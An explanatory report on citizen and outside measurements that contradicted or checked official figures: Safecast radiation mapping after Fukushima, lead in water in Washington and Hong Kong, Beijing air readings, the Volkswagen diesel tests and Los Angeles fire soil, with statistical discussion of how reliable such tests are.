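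Safecast's readings also pass through a reporting chain, and Michigan's officials removed two of Flint's samples at the second step of theirs. Safecast publishes the filtered data and the script that produces them, so outsiders can examine how it handles the readings. Volunteers also often drive the same roads without planning to, which makes a faulty device stand out from the others.

The device's tube has a thin mica window 45 millimetres across and detects alpha, beta and gamma radiation. *Response of the bGeigie Nano and CzechRad Monitors to Secondary Cosmic Radiation* (Kuča, Helebrant and Bossew, 2024) gives the tube's conversion factor as 334 counts per minute for each microsievert per hour. At ordinary background levels the tube registers only one to four counts in five seconds, too few for a reliable reading, so the map uses the average over a minute.

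On a street with radiation of 1 microsievert per hour, averaging the five-second counts over a minute cuts the random error from about 19% to 5%. But a car at 40 kilometres per hour covers about 670 metres in a minute, so averaging blurs a short contaminated stretch into the road on either side. A researcher who wants more detail can use the five-second counts on the memory card.

In 2011, Safecast also worked with Keio University to build a network of more than 300 fixed sensors, which ran for over four years. By August 2017, Safecast had a newer network of 45, including 16 in Fukushima to help detect new releases from the plant, according to Brown, Franken and colleagues (2017) in *The Safecast Report*.

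By then the project had collected over 75 million readings and covered almost all of Japan's major roads. Safecast roughly estimated that 3,000 people had contributed, but twelve upload accounts had each logged more than a million readings. In August 2026 Safecast reported over 150 million radiation readings, about 5,000 volunteers and measurements from 102 countries. Its total of almost 263 million includes other kinds of environmental measurements.

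The public map has not kept up with the data. Kuča and colleagues found it inactive in October 2024. In August 2025 Rob Oudendijk, a Safecast developer, wrote in the discussion *You can load the Safecast Map as a layer in QGIS* (Helebrant, 2025) that the map's images dated from 4 August 2023. He was testing a replacement that December, according to *Missing data* (Oudendijk, 2025), and a new map was online by August 2026. It includes an AI assistant, and Safecast advises users to consult official sources for critical safety decisions. Bonner says volunteers still pay for most of the work themselves.

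### What the volunteers contradicted

On their early drives, volunteers found radically different radiation levels from one street to the next, so a parent could not tell from a city's average whether the road to school had one of the higher levels. Franken says volunteers choose to measure around their own schools, workplaces and homes, which makes their readings more relevant to people's lives.

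Many evacuees had gone to Koriyama, a city outside the evacuation zone. Norio Watanabe, a teacher who lived there, assumed that it was safe until he took measurements, and then he sent his children away. Sadamaru Okano, a Buddhist priest elsewhere in the region, had been measuring local radiation since 2007, so unlike the volunteers in Flint, he had a record from before the disaster. After the accident he found levels 50 times higher than natural radiation. He recalls that the news and the authorities were telling people at the time that there was nothing to worry about. Both men's accounts are personal recollections, and a high reading in one place does not show the radiation levels in the rest of a town.

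Franken says that volunteers' early readings also suggested that the 20-kilometre limit of the circular evacuation zone had no basis in the data, and that some evacuees had moved from areas with less radiation to areas with more. NAIIC confirms that some evacuees ended up in places with high radiation.

Whether Safecast changed the evacuation zones is less certain. Bonner writes that its work forced a change in evacuation policy, and Franken has said that data from independent groups and an American aerial survey helped to correct the zones, but both men are describing their own project. The government evacuated the contaminated areas outside its original circle around late April, and Safecast drew up its plan only in the middle of that month. Its volunteers cannot have had much data by then, though they may have influenced later changes.

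In 2012 and 2013, Safecast measured radiation road by road across the cities of Minamisoma, Koriyama and Tamura. It worked with the municipalities, which wanted independent figures to offer residents alongside the government's. WBUR (2013) reported that volunteers also checked the government's readings in places it had declared successfully decontaminated.

The main official failures in Fukushima were therefore a shortage of working instruments in the first days, averages that hid differences important to residents, and delays in sharing what officials knew.

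### Comparing Safecast with official surveys

Experts often dismissed measurements like these as unreliable, according to Science Connected Magazine's *Citizen Scientists Measure Nuclear Radiation After Fukushima*. They had some reason to, since amateurs had assembled the devices and used them without supervision. Several researchers have since compared Safecast's data with official surveys.

In *Validating Safecast data*, Coletti, Hultquist and colleagues (2017) compared volunteers' Safecast readings with measurements that the US Department of Energy and the National Nuclear Security Administration made from aircraft shortly after the accident. The two datasets were highly correlated, though the aerial values were generally higher. The researchers concluded that the correlation alone makes Safecast a viable source for detecting and monitoring radiation.

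A correlation shows whether two sets of values rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. It would have been just as high if every volunteer's device had shown half the true dose rate. The result therefore supports using Safecast's map to compare radiation levels on two streets, but not to decide whether either exceeds a limit.

Hultquist and Cervone (2018), in *Citizen monitoring during hazards*, compared Safecast's readings with a joint US and Japanese government aerial survey. They converted the readings to the same unit, adjusted for natural radiation and for the decay of caesium between measurement dates, and compared the places both sources covered at several levels of detail. They found similar patterns across the map and statistically significant correlations, although with so many readings even a weak correlation can be statistically significant. The study is also not fully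 independent of the earlier one, because Hultquist and Cervone both worked on that too.

Nursal, Okuda and Yamada (2016), a group at Hiroshima University, directly compared volunteer and official readings in *Potential of Crowdsourcing Approach on Monitoring Radioactivity in Fukushima Prefecture*. They used seven official surveys from 2011 to 2013, in which scientists had also taken readings from cars. They matched each survey with Safecast readings from about the same time, divided the prefecture into squares 100 metres across, and averaged the readings in each square. They then fitted a straight line to the results for each period. The slope shows how much the Safecast reading rises for each rise of 1 microsievert per hour in the official reading, so a slope of 1 would mean that the two rise equally.

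| Official survey | Slope | Fall since June 2011, official | Fall since June 2011, Safecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | 0.65 | – | – |
| December 2011 | 0.56 | 25% | 34% |
| March 2012 | 0.51 | 36% | 50% |
| August–October 2012 | 0.70 | 46% | 47% |
| November–December 2012 | 0.38 | 56% | 64% |
| June–August 2013 | 0.68 | 60% | 65% |
| November–December 2013 | 0.48 | 61% | 72% |

Both sources show radiation falling by well over half in two and a half years. But the slopes mean Safecast's readings rose 30% to 62% less than the official ones. Nursal and colleagues describe the volunteers' values as 40% to 70% lower, but that appears to be the range of the slopes, not of the shortfall.

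A gap of this size could matter to a resident. The threshold for an evacuation order is 3.8 microsieverts per hour, according to Jiji Press' *70 Pct of Fukushima Now Sees Radiation Levels near National Average* (2026). Based on the June 2011 slope, a place that officials measured at 3.8 would have had a Safecast reading of roughly 2.6, so someone relying on the volunteers' map would have thought it was well under the threshold.

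The slopes are lowest in winter and early spring. Snow on the ground blocks some of the radiation, and Nursal and colleagues note that the official database corrects for snow but Safecast's does not. The method may also explain part of the gap, because the two sources rarely measured exactly the same spot, and such random mismatches in the official values flatten a fitted line.

A more recent conference abstract, *Evaluating Radiation Data Discrepancies in Fukushima* (Yasmint, Yamamoto and Ishigaki, 2024), compares official data with Safecast's for the period after the government's decontamination work. It reports discrepancies but does not give their size.

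Safecast's radiation values were generally lower than the official ones measured from American aircraft and from official cars. If anything, its map understated the radiation, even though many of the volunteers distrusted the government and a critic might have expected them to exaggerate.

### Why readings from the ground and the air differ

Detectors in an aircraft and a car can record different dose rates for the same street on the same day, even if both work properly. Nursal and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the dose rate at ground level comes from within 60 metres. A detector hundreds of metres up receives gamma rays from a much wider area, and analysts then use its readings to estimate the dose rate near the ground. The result averages roads, roofs, fields and woods, so it cannot show a contaminated ditch beside a clean road.

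Detectors in cars also measure radiation only along roads, and rain and wind remove caesium from asphalt more easily than from soil. *Individual Radiation Exposure Dose Due to Support Activities at Safe Shelters*, by researchers who worked at evacuation centres in Fukushima, reports that dose rates on unsealed ground were on average 1.3 times those on pavement, and up to 2.1 times. This could explain part of the difference between Safecast and the aerial surveys. It cannot explain the gap that the Hiroshima group found, because the official scientists in that comparison also drove on roads.

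Nursal and colleagues suspect that gap came from the way volunteers mounted the device. It hung at one side window, where the body of the car and the thick steel case behind the tube blocked radiation from other directions. Kuča and colleagues describe a laboratory test in Germany that measured the effect of direction. With its tube facing a narrow beam of gamma rays, a bGeigie Nano registered 361 counts per minute for each microsievert per hour. Side-on to the beam, it registered 238, so a device using 334 as its conversion factor would have shown a dose rate 29% too low. On a street, radiation comes from all over the ground, so the effect there is probably different.

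The conversion from counts to dose rate adds further uncertainty. Kuča and colleagues could not find out how Safecast arrived at its factor of 334, and they describe the device's calibration as not very well documented. Safecast's older map used 350, which makes every dose rate about 5% lower. Coletti and colleagues had to convert counts to another unit, and they thanked Safecast participants, who knew the devices best, for helping them. Their check on Safecast therefore depended partly on its own members. A mistake in the factor would have changed all the readings by the same proportion without affecting the correlation.

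Two accurate readings taken a year apart in the same garden should differ, even if nobody has cleaned it and no rain has washed the soil away, because the caesium in the fallout decays. According to CNIC's *15 Years After the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, caesium-134, one of the two main forms, loses half its radioactivity in about two years, while caesium-137 takes 30.

### Testing food and soil

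Caesium can also irradiate people from inside if they eat it. NAIIC found that neither the government nor the prefecture had prepared plans to collect data on this exposure. A Geiger counter is little help, because food can contain enough caesium to be worth avoiding without noticeably raising the count.

Suppose a kilogram of mushrooms gives off 100 gamma rays per second, or 6,000 per minute. If one in a hundred reaches a tube held nearby, and the tube detects one in a hundred of those, the mushrooms add 0.6 counts per minute. Natural background might add 30 counts per minute, with a random error of about five. Beta particles would add little, since most never leave the mushrooms.

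A food laboratory uses a gamma spectrometer instead. A technician weighs the sample and places it beside a crystal inside a thick lead shield, which keeps out most of the background radiation. When a gamma ray hits the crystal, it produces a flash of light whose brightness depends on the energy the ray deposits. Each radioactive substance emits gamma rays of particular energies (662 kiloelectronvolts for caesium-137, for example), so the technician can tell which substances are present. She uses the number of flashes at each energy to calculate how much of each substance the sample contains, in becquerels (decays per second) per kilogram.

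The same method works for soil. It can distinguish fallout from naturally occurring uranium and thorium. It can also distinguish caesium-134 from caesium-137, which helps to predict how fast the radiation will fade. A Geiger counter shows only that radiation is present, not what is emitting it. A hotspot that residents found in Tokyo in 2011, for example, came from a source unrelated to Fukushima. Safecast's new map can also accept gamma spectra, according to Oudendijk.

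Residents of Odaka, a district of Minamisoma that people had to leave in 2011, run a laboratory of this sort to test local food. They also make a colour-coded map of radiation levels. Associated Press' *15 years after Fukushima meltdown, an innkeeper makes radiation surveys* (2026) shows Tomoko Kobayashi, a local innkeeper, holding the map. Twice a year, she and her colleagues spend two weeks measuring radiation at hundreds of sites, Fine Day Radio reports. She says they have to keep measuring because the government behaves as if the radiation no longer existed.

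By December 2025 the dose rate was 0.1 microsieverts per hour or less in about 70% of the prefecture, close to the national average, according to official data reported by Jiji Press. This is consistent with Kobayashi's account, which says only that the radiation is still there. The official figure measures radiation in the air over wide areas, so residents still have to get mushrooms from a particular wood tested to know whether they are fit to eat.

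## Where else have outside measurements overturned official figures?

Outsiders have also contradicted officials over lead in the water in Washington and Hong Kong, smog in Beijing, diesel exhaust on American roads and soil in burned areas of Los Angeles. In some cases officials had a misleading figure, as in Flint, while in others they gave assurances without any measurements to support them.

### Washington, DC: lead in water and in blood

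Tap water in Washington, D.C., contained dangerous amounts of lead from 2001 to 2004. *Out of Plumb*, an article on water treatment, attributes this to a switch of disinfectant from chlorine to chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia. Chloramine leaves fewer by-products that may cause cancer than chlorine does, but the switch also broke up the mineral scale that had covered the inside of the city's lead pipes. About 23,000 customers had lead service lines.

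EPA found in June 2004 that the city's water utility had withheld six high lead results in 2001, dropped half of the homes that had tested high from later rounds, and avoided homes it knew to be at high risk. By late 2003 the utility had surveyed 6,118 homes more openly. About two thirds had more than 15 parts per billion of lead, over a third had more than 50, and 157 homes had more than 300. Its notice to customers that November omitted the words "in their drinking water" from the required warning. According to House Science Committee Democrats' *Subcommittee Investigates CDC's Environmental Health Policies and Practices*, the public first learned of the results from the *Washington Post* in January 2004.

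Marc Edwards, who later worked with Flint's residents, was studying leaks in Washington's copper pipes in 2003 when he tested one home's water with a portable meter that could read up to 140 parts per billion of lead. The water exceeded that limit even after he diluted it to a tenth of its strength, so it held well over 1,000 parts per billion. The utility threatened to cut off his data and funding unless he stopped working with affected homeowners. But by then the utility's own survey had already confirmed that there was lead in the water. The longer dispute was about whether it had harmed children.

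In March 2004, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a reassuring report, *Blood Lead Levels in Residents of Homes with Elevated Lead in Tap Water*, which concluded that the water in Washington, D.C., might have contributed to a small increase in blood lead. According to an Environmental Protection Agency fact sheet, the city's health department had tested 201 residents of 98 homes with more than 300 parts per billion of lead in their water. No child aged six months to 15 years had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, the official level of concern at the time.

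This was weaker evidence than it seemed. Residents had already read about the lead, and anyone who had stopped drinking tap water would have had less lead in their blood by the time they were tested. The group also included adults and teenagers, but lead does most harm to small children. If 15 of the 201 were under six, and one in ten small children in such homes had a raised lead level, the chance of finding none among the 15 would be 0.9^15, or about 21%.

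A larger screening programme did find some children with raised levels. *Elevated Lead in Drinking Water in Washington, DC, 2003–2004* (Guidotti, Calhoun and colleagues, 2007) reports that the health department tested 6,834 residents between February and July 2004. Of the 2,342 children aged six months to six years, 65 (2.8%) were above 10 micrograms. This screening also began after the newspaper reports, so it could not measure the children's blood lead at its peak.

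In 2009 Edwards, his colleague Simoni Triantafyllidou and the paediatrician Dana Best published an analysis of blood tests from before and during the contamination. The number of babies and toddlers with elevated levels had risen more than fourfold, according to a summary by EWG, an environmental advocacy group. The team analysed the tests and published the results independently of officials, and looked at the age group most likely to be harmed.

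CDC at first stood by its article and repeated that no child had reached 10 micrograms, even in the homes with the most lead in their water. Meanwhile, a congressional subcommittee was investigating the data. Miller wrote in *Miller Letter to Mayor Fenty Regarding the Lead in Water Crisis* that city and federal officials had known of a major gap in the blood tests before CDC published. In May 2010, CDC acknowledged that its reassurance had left out a worrying result from a second study. In that study, children in homes with a lead water pipe were more than twice as likely as other Washington children to have reached 10 micrograms.

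The water had improved long before that admission, because the treatment plant began adding orthophosphate in August 2004. But officials had also relied on replacing lead pipes, often only the publicly owned half of each one. In June 2010 CDC reported preliminary evidence that partial replacement did not lower children's blood lead and might raise it. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, also reported that CDC had no policy of checking how others used its publications, although CDC had asked the utility in 2008 to correct a statement in a fact sheet. Washington's officials had left out high results and sampled the wrong homes in the early rounds, and federal officials explained the health data badly in 2004.

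### Hong Kong: a new housing estate

On 5 July 2015 Helena Wong, a Democratic Party legislator in Hong Kong, announced that her party had found excessive lead in the tap water at Kai Ching Estate, a new public housing development. Hong Kong's limit was 10 micrograms per litre (10 parts per billion).

Officials had no lead measurements of their own for these taps, because their checks before approving a new building's plumbing did not then include lead. They had assumed that new pipes were safe. The party chose which estate to test, but it sent the samples to one of six government-authorised laboratories, so officials could not easily call the laboratory incompetent. A pro-government legislator still accused the party of scaremongering. The press later reported that her husband was a director of the estate's contractor.

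The Housing Authority, which runs the estate, soon confirmed the contamination. A government task force traced it to the solder joining the pipes. Solder from Kai Ching contained up to 41% lead, while the standard allowed 0.07%. Contractors had used prefabricated plumbing and similar joints elsewhere, so officials had reason to check other estates. By 10 September they had found excessive lead at 11 estates and none at 64 others, although they had not tested every block or tap in those 64.

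Private owners and schools also commissioned tests. Water from a tap in one luxury development contained 41 micrograms of lead per litre. The English Schools Foundation took more than 300 samples at its 21 schools and found elevated lead at four. The education secretary at first refused to extend official testing to schools, saying that many had fitted filters. On 3 September, however, the government agreed to test the water in kindergartens.

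The government supplied bottled water to about 30,000 households, and the contractors agreed to replace the pipes. In May 2016 a commission of inquiry blamed a "collective" failure of government departments and held no individual responsible. Wong never named her laboratory, though she said that the chief secretary and a health official had each asked her to, and that the government had made enquiries at laboratories. Even a competent laboratory may worry about losing contracts if it depends on official authorisation.

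### Beijing: fine particles by the hour

In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing put an air monitor on its roof and began posting hourly readings on Twitter. The monitor measured PM2.5, particles no more than 2.5 micrometres across, which can travel deep into the lungs. Beijing's published index used PM10, which also includes coarser dust, and averaged readings over a whole day and many stations.

Both sets of readings could be accurate and still give residents very different impressions. If the air holds 50 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre for 20 hours and 350 for the other four, the daily average is 100. A parent who sees only that average cannot tell which four hours to keep a child indoors. The embassy also converted its readings to the American scale, which put some levels of pollution in a worse category than the Chinese scale did.

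In November 2010 the US embassy's air-quality reading in Beijing went above 500, the top of the American scale, and its automated account described the air as "crazy bad". Chinese officials objected that one monitor could not represent a city as large as Beijing. They were right, since a roof near a busy road may have dirtier air than a distant suburb. But that did not explain why they were not publishing fine-particle readings from their own stations.

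Beijing began publishing hourly PM2.5 readings in January 2012, and other large Chinese cities followed. That June, a senior environment official still asked foreign embassies to stop issuing their own. Beijing's official figures had failed residents mainly because they left out the most harmful particles and used averages that hid the worst hours. The embassy's monitor was independent of the city, but it belonged to another government with its own interests.

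### Diesel cars: the laboratory and the road

A car maker cannot sell a model in the United States until EPA has certified that its exhaust meets the legal limits. The maker supplies most of the evidence, just as water utilities supply lead results. In the standard test, a technician drives the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds, while instruments analyse the exhaust. The fixed pattern makes results comparable between cars, but because makers know it in advance, they can design a car to detect the test.

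The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to find out how clean American diesels were in ordinary driving. The engineers put portable analysers in three diesel cars, connected them to the exhaust pipes and drove in cities, on motorways and up hills. They measured the concentration of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog, and used the exhaust flow and distance travelled to calculate the amount emitted per kilometre. They published their results in 2014.

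Two of the three cars were Volkswagens, which passed in California's official laboratory but emitted many times the legal limit on the road. The third car, from another maker, stayed at or below the limit in most of its road tests, so neither diesel engines in general nor the portable equipment could easily explain the Volkswagen results.

The engineers had tested only three cars and did not accuse anyone of cheating. Regulators in California and at EPA took the results to Volkswagen, which blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update their software. California retested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much on the road. The regulators then threatened to withhold approval of the company's next diesel models. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software detected when a car was undergoing a laboratory test and turned on the full emission controls only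 then. It had sold about 11 million cars with such software worldwide.

The official laboratory had measured the exhaust correctly, but the problem appeared only outside the laboratory, so repeating the same test more carefully would never have exposed it. The West Virginia engineers needed a portable instrument to find it, and regulators with the power to refuse a certificate then had to follow up on their findings.

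### Los Angeles: soil after the fires

In January 2025 wildfires destroyed more than 16,000 buildings in Altadena and Pacific Palisades, two communities in Los Angeles County, according to YubaNet's *Digging beneath the surface* (2026). The Eaton fire burned Altadena, where most houses were built before the United States banned lead paint in 1978. The Army Corps of Engineers cleared the debris and removed up to six inches (15 centimetres) of soil from beneath the burnt buildings. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which paid for the work, would not pay to test the soil that remained.

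FEMA argued that removing six inches of soil was enough and that any deeper contamination predated the fire. But disaster agencies had tested the soil after every major California wildfire since 2007, and about 20% of cleared lots still failed the state's standards after one layer was removed. The Los Angeles Times' *When FEMA failed to test soil for toxic substances after the L.A. fires* (2025) describes how crews used to return to such lots, dig deeper and test again. After another southern California fire in November 2024, the state paid for testing, and 35 of 133 lots needed a second round of digging.

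The newspaper's reporters collected soil in March 2025 at 20 cleared lots and 20 surviving homes. At each property they mixed soil from five points into one sample and sent it to a state-certified laboratory, which tested for 17 metals. Soil from two of the ten cleared lots in Altadena exceeded California's limits. On one of them, soil where the Corps had cleared a small outbuilding contained 290 milligrams of lead per kilogram, compared with the state's limit of 80 for homes.

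Ten lots are too few to give a reliable percentage, and the 95% confidence interval for two out of ten runs from about 3% to 56%. The Los Angeles Times combined its results with data from earlier fires to suggest that more than a thousand cleared lots might still be contaminated. The reporters' own samples could not support that estimate, but they did show that removing six inches of soil did not always work.

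A local garden designer then trained homeowners to collect about 300 samples of ash and soil from 32 burnt properties and send them to Duke University. After the cleanup, the group took more than 100 further samples at 17 of the properties, each within about a metre of an original spot, so the university's scientists could compare the same places before and after. The Corps had no such comparison. Dossou, Kelly and colleagues (2026) report in *Urban conflagrations* that 50% of ash samples exceeded 80 milligrams per kilogram before the cleanup, and 24% of samples from the cleared foundations did afterwards. The share above 200, EPA's national screening level, fell from 28% to under 5%.

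The county had also hired a consultancy to sample cleared lots. LAist's *Testing finds high lead levels in Eaton and Palisades fire burn zones* gives the county's early results for Altadena, where about 27% of samples from cleared lots exceeded the state limit for lead, compared with 44% from lots still awaiting cleanup. The county's final figure for cleared lots was 20%, according to LAist. The cleanup had therefore helped a great deal, which critics of the federal agencies sometimes overlooked.

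In January 2026, FEMA changed its position and agreed to pay for EPA to test 100 lots chosen at random from about 5,600, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FEMA to pay for lead testing at 100 homes destroyed in Eaton fire* (2026). The newspaper had already obtained inspectors' reports of poor work, including a case in which a crew was told to dump ash on a neighbour's land. EPA tested only for lead, and only where the main building had stood. At each of two depths, it mixed soil from 30 points into one sample.

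Andrew Whelton, an engineer at Purdue University who studies disasters, objected that mixing so many samples hides small patches of heavy contamination. Suppose that 29 of the 30 points have 30 milligrams of lead per kilogram and the last has 1,000. The mixture has about 62, so the lot passes the state's limit. Mixing five points, including the contaminated one, would give 224. But five randomly chosen points would miss a patch covering a thirtieth of the area about 84% of the time. EPA's method is better for estimating a lot's average than for detecting a dangerous corner where a child might dig, and at that second task it is worse than mixing fewer samples. The newspaper's reporters had also mixed their samples, so Whelton's objection applies to them too, though less strongly.

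EPA (2026) announced in May that the results confirmed the cleanup had worked. Lead in the surface soil was below the federal level of 200 on 95 of the 100 lots, with a median of 31. One of its directors said residents "should feel confident that those areas of their property are safe to use now". The announcement did not mention California's limit of 80. The Los Angeles Times' *Feds declare Eaton fire was a cleanup success. Their testing shows otherwise* (2026) reported from EPA's unpublished report that 17 of the lots exceeded that limit and that the highest had 705.

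Officials and outsiders had by then found similar amounts of lead on cleared land:

| Who tested | Cleared land tested | Share above California's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | 10 Altadena lots | 2 lots, counting all metals |
| Los Angeles County | Lots in the Eaton fire area | 20% of samples |
| Dossou and colleagues | 17 properties in both fire areas | 24% of samples |
| EPA | 100 random lots in the Eaton fire area | 17% of lots |

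The percentages are not strictly comparable, since some count samples and others count lots. EPA's percentage is the best guide to the whole area because the agency chose its lots at random. If 17% of all 5,600 lots exceed the state's limit, that is about 950 lots, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 600 to 1,400. The remaining argument is about which limit should apply. Daniel Richter, who oversaw the Duke study, told YubaNet that having two limits needlessly confuses the public and that the limits need a technical review.

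None of these tests showed how much of the lead came from the fire. Dossou and colleagues think that lead in yards and along kerbs was probably there before the fire, as FEMA had argued about deeper soil. The University of Southern California has tested more than 6,000 samples from over 3,000 households across the county. Ferreira (2026), in *After the Palisades and Eaton fires, USC research offers new answers for communities*, reports that the university's scientists also found old and new lead hard to tell apart. On average, one sample from a property had about twice as much lead as another a few feet away. Lead is a risk to toddlers who swallow soil whatever its source, but the source affects who ought to pay for removing it.

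Officials have offered much more testing than cleanup. The county approved $3 million for free soil tests, according to CBS News' *EPA to test soil at 100 properties in Eaton Fire burn scar*. EPA sent results and advice to the owners of lots above the federal level. MyNewsLA's *LA County Launches $1 Million Eaton Fire Soil Cleanup Program* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the county opened a $1 million pilot to test and remove contaminated soil at about 20 properties. Applicants must already live in a habitable home on the property, so owners of cleared lots who have not yet rebuilt cannot apply.

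### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Official position | Outside measurement | Outcome | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Little effect on children's blood lead | Elevated levels in babies and toddlers up more than fourfold | CDC qualified its statement in 2010 | High results left out, then health data badly explained |
| Hong Kong | New plumbing assumed safe | Lead above 10 micrograms per litre at one estate | Officials confirmed it and found lead at 10 more estates | No measurement |
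| Beijing | Daily index based on coarser particles | Hourly fine-particle readings, sometimes above 500 on the US index | City published its own hourly readings from 2012 | Relevant data missing from the published figure |
| Diesel cars | Cars met the limit in the laboratory | Two of three cars far over the limit on the road | Volkswagen admitted cheating in 2015 | Measurement in the wrong place |
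| Los Angeles | Removing six inches of soil was enough | 2 of 10 cleared Altadena lots over state limits | EPA tested 100 lots in 2026; little further cleanup | No measurement, then results judged only by the weaker limit |

These cases are famous because the outsiders were at least mostly right. They cannot show how often outside tests contradict official figures. Suppose residents run 1,000 tests in a year and 950 agree with the official figure. If reporters write about 20 of the other 50, a reader who knows only those 20 will think officials are nearly always wrong.

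Some of the sources that reported alarming results also reported unremarkable ones. Of the 20 properties that the Los Angeles Times tested in the Palisades fire area, 19 met California's limits, and the Los Angeles County Department of Public Health's *Public Health Releases Final Findings of Soil Testing in Fire-Impacted Areas* (2025) likewise reported no widespread contamination there. The University of Southern California found no countywide contamination with arsenic or mercury after the fires. Householders have little reason to tell anyone about a clean test, and journals have little reason to publish it. To find out how often outsiders and officials agree, researchers would have to list the outside tests before anyone knew the results and follow up every one.

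## How reliable is outside testing, and when has it misled people?

An outside test can give a wrong result because the instrument is inaccurate, because someone collects the sample badly, or because the people who take part differ from those who do not. Each error needs its own check, since a better instrument cannot correct a badly collected sample, and collecting many samples properly does not make the homes tested representative.

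### Instruments and test kits

The most direct way to check volunteers' results is to have professionals test the same samples. Baalbaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2019) did this for *Citizen science in Lebanon* in a village of about 40,000 people with no sewers, where septic tanks may leak into the wells. The American University of Beirut trained 26 volunteers, most of them women, to use simple field kits. The volunteers and university staff then separately tested samples from six wells and two storage tanks. The samples were coded so that testers' expectations about a particular well could not affect the results.

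The volunteers' and the university's results did not differ significantly on seven of the nine physical and chemical tests. For nitrate, the volunteers' average was 15.7 milligrams per litre and the university's was 15.1. The volunteers' results were significantly higher for hardness (330 against 315) and lower for phosphate (0.35 against 0.52). In the hardness test, the tester adds drops until a dye changes colour, and Baalbaki and colleagues think the volunteers found the change hard to judge. A 5% error in hardness matters little to anyone drinking the water, but a phosphate result that is a third too low could hide pollution from farms or sewage.

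The volunteers did worst on bacteria. In summer, they and the university both reported results for faecal coliforms, which indicate sewage, in 12 samples. The university found them in four samples, but the volunteers found them in only one of those four, and also in a sample where the university found none. Twelve samples are too few for a precise error rate, but missing sewage is worse than reporting it where there is none. In late 2018 a well owner and the municipality rejected a finding of bacteria by the village's new water committee, and testing stopped for almost two months. The committee may have been right, but it was relying on the kind of test that volunteers had done worst on.

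Home water test kits are unregulated, and people who buy them usually have no university to check their results. UMass Amherst's *Are At-Home Water Tests Worth It* describes how engineers there compared eight kits for iron, copper, manganese and fluoride with laboratory measurements and found large differences. Kits for a single substance were generally more accurate than those that claim to measure a dozen. None of the multi-substance kits detected low levels of iron, and most kits underestimated high levels. The instructions also differed on how much iron is acceptable, with one kit calling up to 0.3 parts per million "OK" and others giving zero as the ideal. Emily Kumpel, the senior researcher, said that many kits work well in purified water but that minerals in real tap water interfere with them.

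The engineers did not test for lead, but *Challenges of Detecting Lead in Drinking Water Using at-Home Test Kits* (2021) tested 16 brands of lead test kit. Twelve had detection limits of 5,000 to 20,000 parts per billion. The highest reading in Virginia Tech's 2015 survey of Flint was 1,051 parts per billion, so those 12 brands would not have detected lead in any home surveyed.

A better type of kit, a strip that gives a yes-or-no result, detected dissolved lead at levels that matter for drinking water. But it missed lead particles, which made up much of the lead in LeeAnne Walters's water. Adding lemon juice or vinegar helped because the acid dissolved some of the particles.

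Many of these errors make the water look cleaner than it is. Similarly, Safecast's car-mounted counters generally gave lower radiation readings than official surveys. A cheap instrument's reading may therefore deserve more attention when it shows a problem than when it shows none, provided a laboratory repeats the test.

### Collecting the sample

Volunteers seem to be better at collecting water samples than at analysing them. In Amsterdam, 43 residents watched a video and then sampled their kitchen taps for a study of bacteria, *Microbial drinking water quality deterioration during distribution and household usage* (van der Wielen, Brouwer and colleagues, 2025). A laboratory did most of the analysis within 24 hours. The researchers concluded that the residents had sampled reliably, because none of the results looked unusual compared with those from other homes or from samples that trained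 staff took at the treatment plants. This is weaker evidence than the Lebanese comparison, since no professional sampled the same taps. Comparing results in this way would reveal a badly contaminated bottle but not a small error that everybody made.

The same study shows that results depend heavily on whether the sample comes straight from the tap or from stored water. The researchers measured ATP, a substance in all living cells, to estimate how much life the water contained. In the western part of the city, the average was 2.1 nanograms per litre straight from the tap in the morning and 96 in water that residents had kept in bottles and other containers. A test of stored water would therefore reflect how it was stored rather than the quality of what the supplier delivered.

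Careful testers can also get very different lead results from the same house. For *Tracking reduction of water lead levels in two homes*, Virginia Tech researchers deliberately ran outdoor taps in Flint fast, at 12 to 13 litres a minute, to shake loose as much lead as possible. This is a good test of whether pipes still hold loose lead, but the results can't be compared with the action level, which applies to a litre drawn normally. The legal method tests the first litre, which can miss lead from the service line further back.

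One extreme result from Flint shows why someone has to visit the house. *Efficacy of corrosion control and pipe replacement in reducing citywide lead exposure* (Roy and Edwards, 2020) describes a home where the tap water contained 1,051 parts per billion of lead. To the researchers' surprise, the home had no lead or galvanised iron pipe. The reading looked like an error, but the lead was real and came from solder and brass. The team paid to replace all the plumbing except the last few inches before the kitchen tap. In later rounds of testing, the running water stayed below 10 parts per billion, but the first litre still contained up to 230.

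In another home, samples contained more than 12,000 parts per billion of lead, which prompted claims that the city was still in danger. The laboratory had measured the lead correctly, but Roy and Edwards report that it came from lead fishing sinkers in the plumbing, not from the city's water or pipes. Similarly, the radioactive hotspot that residents found in Tokyo in 2011 was real but had nothing to do with Fukushima. Outside testers who name a cause need evidence for it as well as for the reading.

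### Chance and self-selection in Flint

Forty-two of the first 252 samples that Virginia Tech analysed were above 15 parts per billion. To see whether this could have been bad luck, suppose that Flint was exactly at the limit, with 10% of homes above 15. A random sample of 252 homes would then contain about 25 of them, with a standard deviation of

√(252 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 4.8

About two thirds of such samples would contain between 20 and 30 homes over the limit. Forty-two is 3.5 standard deviations above the expected number, and only about one random sample in 1,400 would contain at least that many.

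The city's own test was much less informative. SAS found that the 95% interval for its 90th percentile included the limit of 15 parts per billion whether or not the two excluded samples were put back. For the 69 samples, the interval ran from 8 to 43 parts per billion. Six of the 69 were above the limit, which is consistent with about 4% to 18% of homes being above it. The equivalent range for the volunteers' survey is 13% to 22%. The two ranges overlap, so the official test was too small to really contradict the residents.

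These calculations assume that every home in Flint was equally likely to take part and that the results from different homes were unrelated. Neither was true. Residents volunteered, and neighbours often have pipes of the same age. For self-selection alone to turn a true share of 10% into the observed 16.7%, homes above the limit would have had to be 1.8 times as likely to take part as other homes:

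(42 ÷ 0.1) ÷ (210 ÷ 0.9) = 1.8

That is plausible, since households with rusty water had more reason to join, and iron and lead tended to occur together in Flint's samples. A larger survey recruited the same way would not have helped. With 2,520 homes, the share would still have been about 16.7%, with a narrower margin of error around a biased figure.

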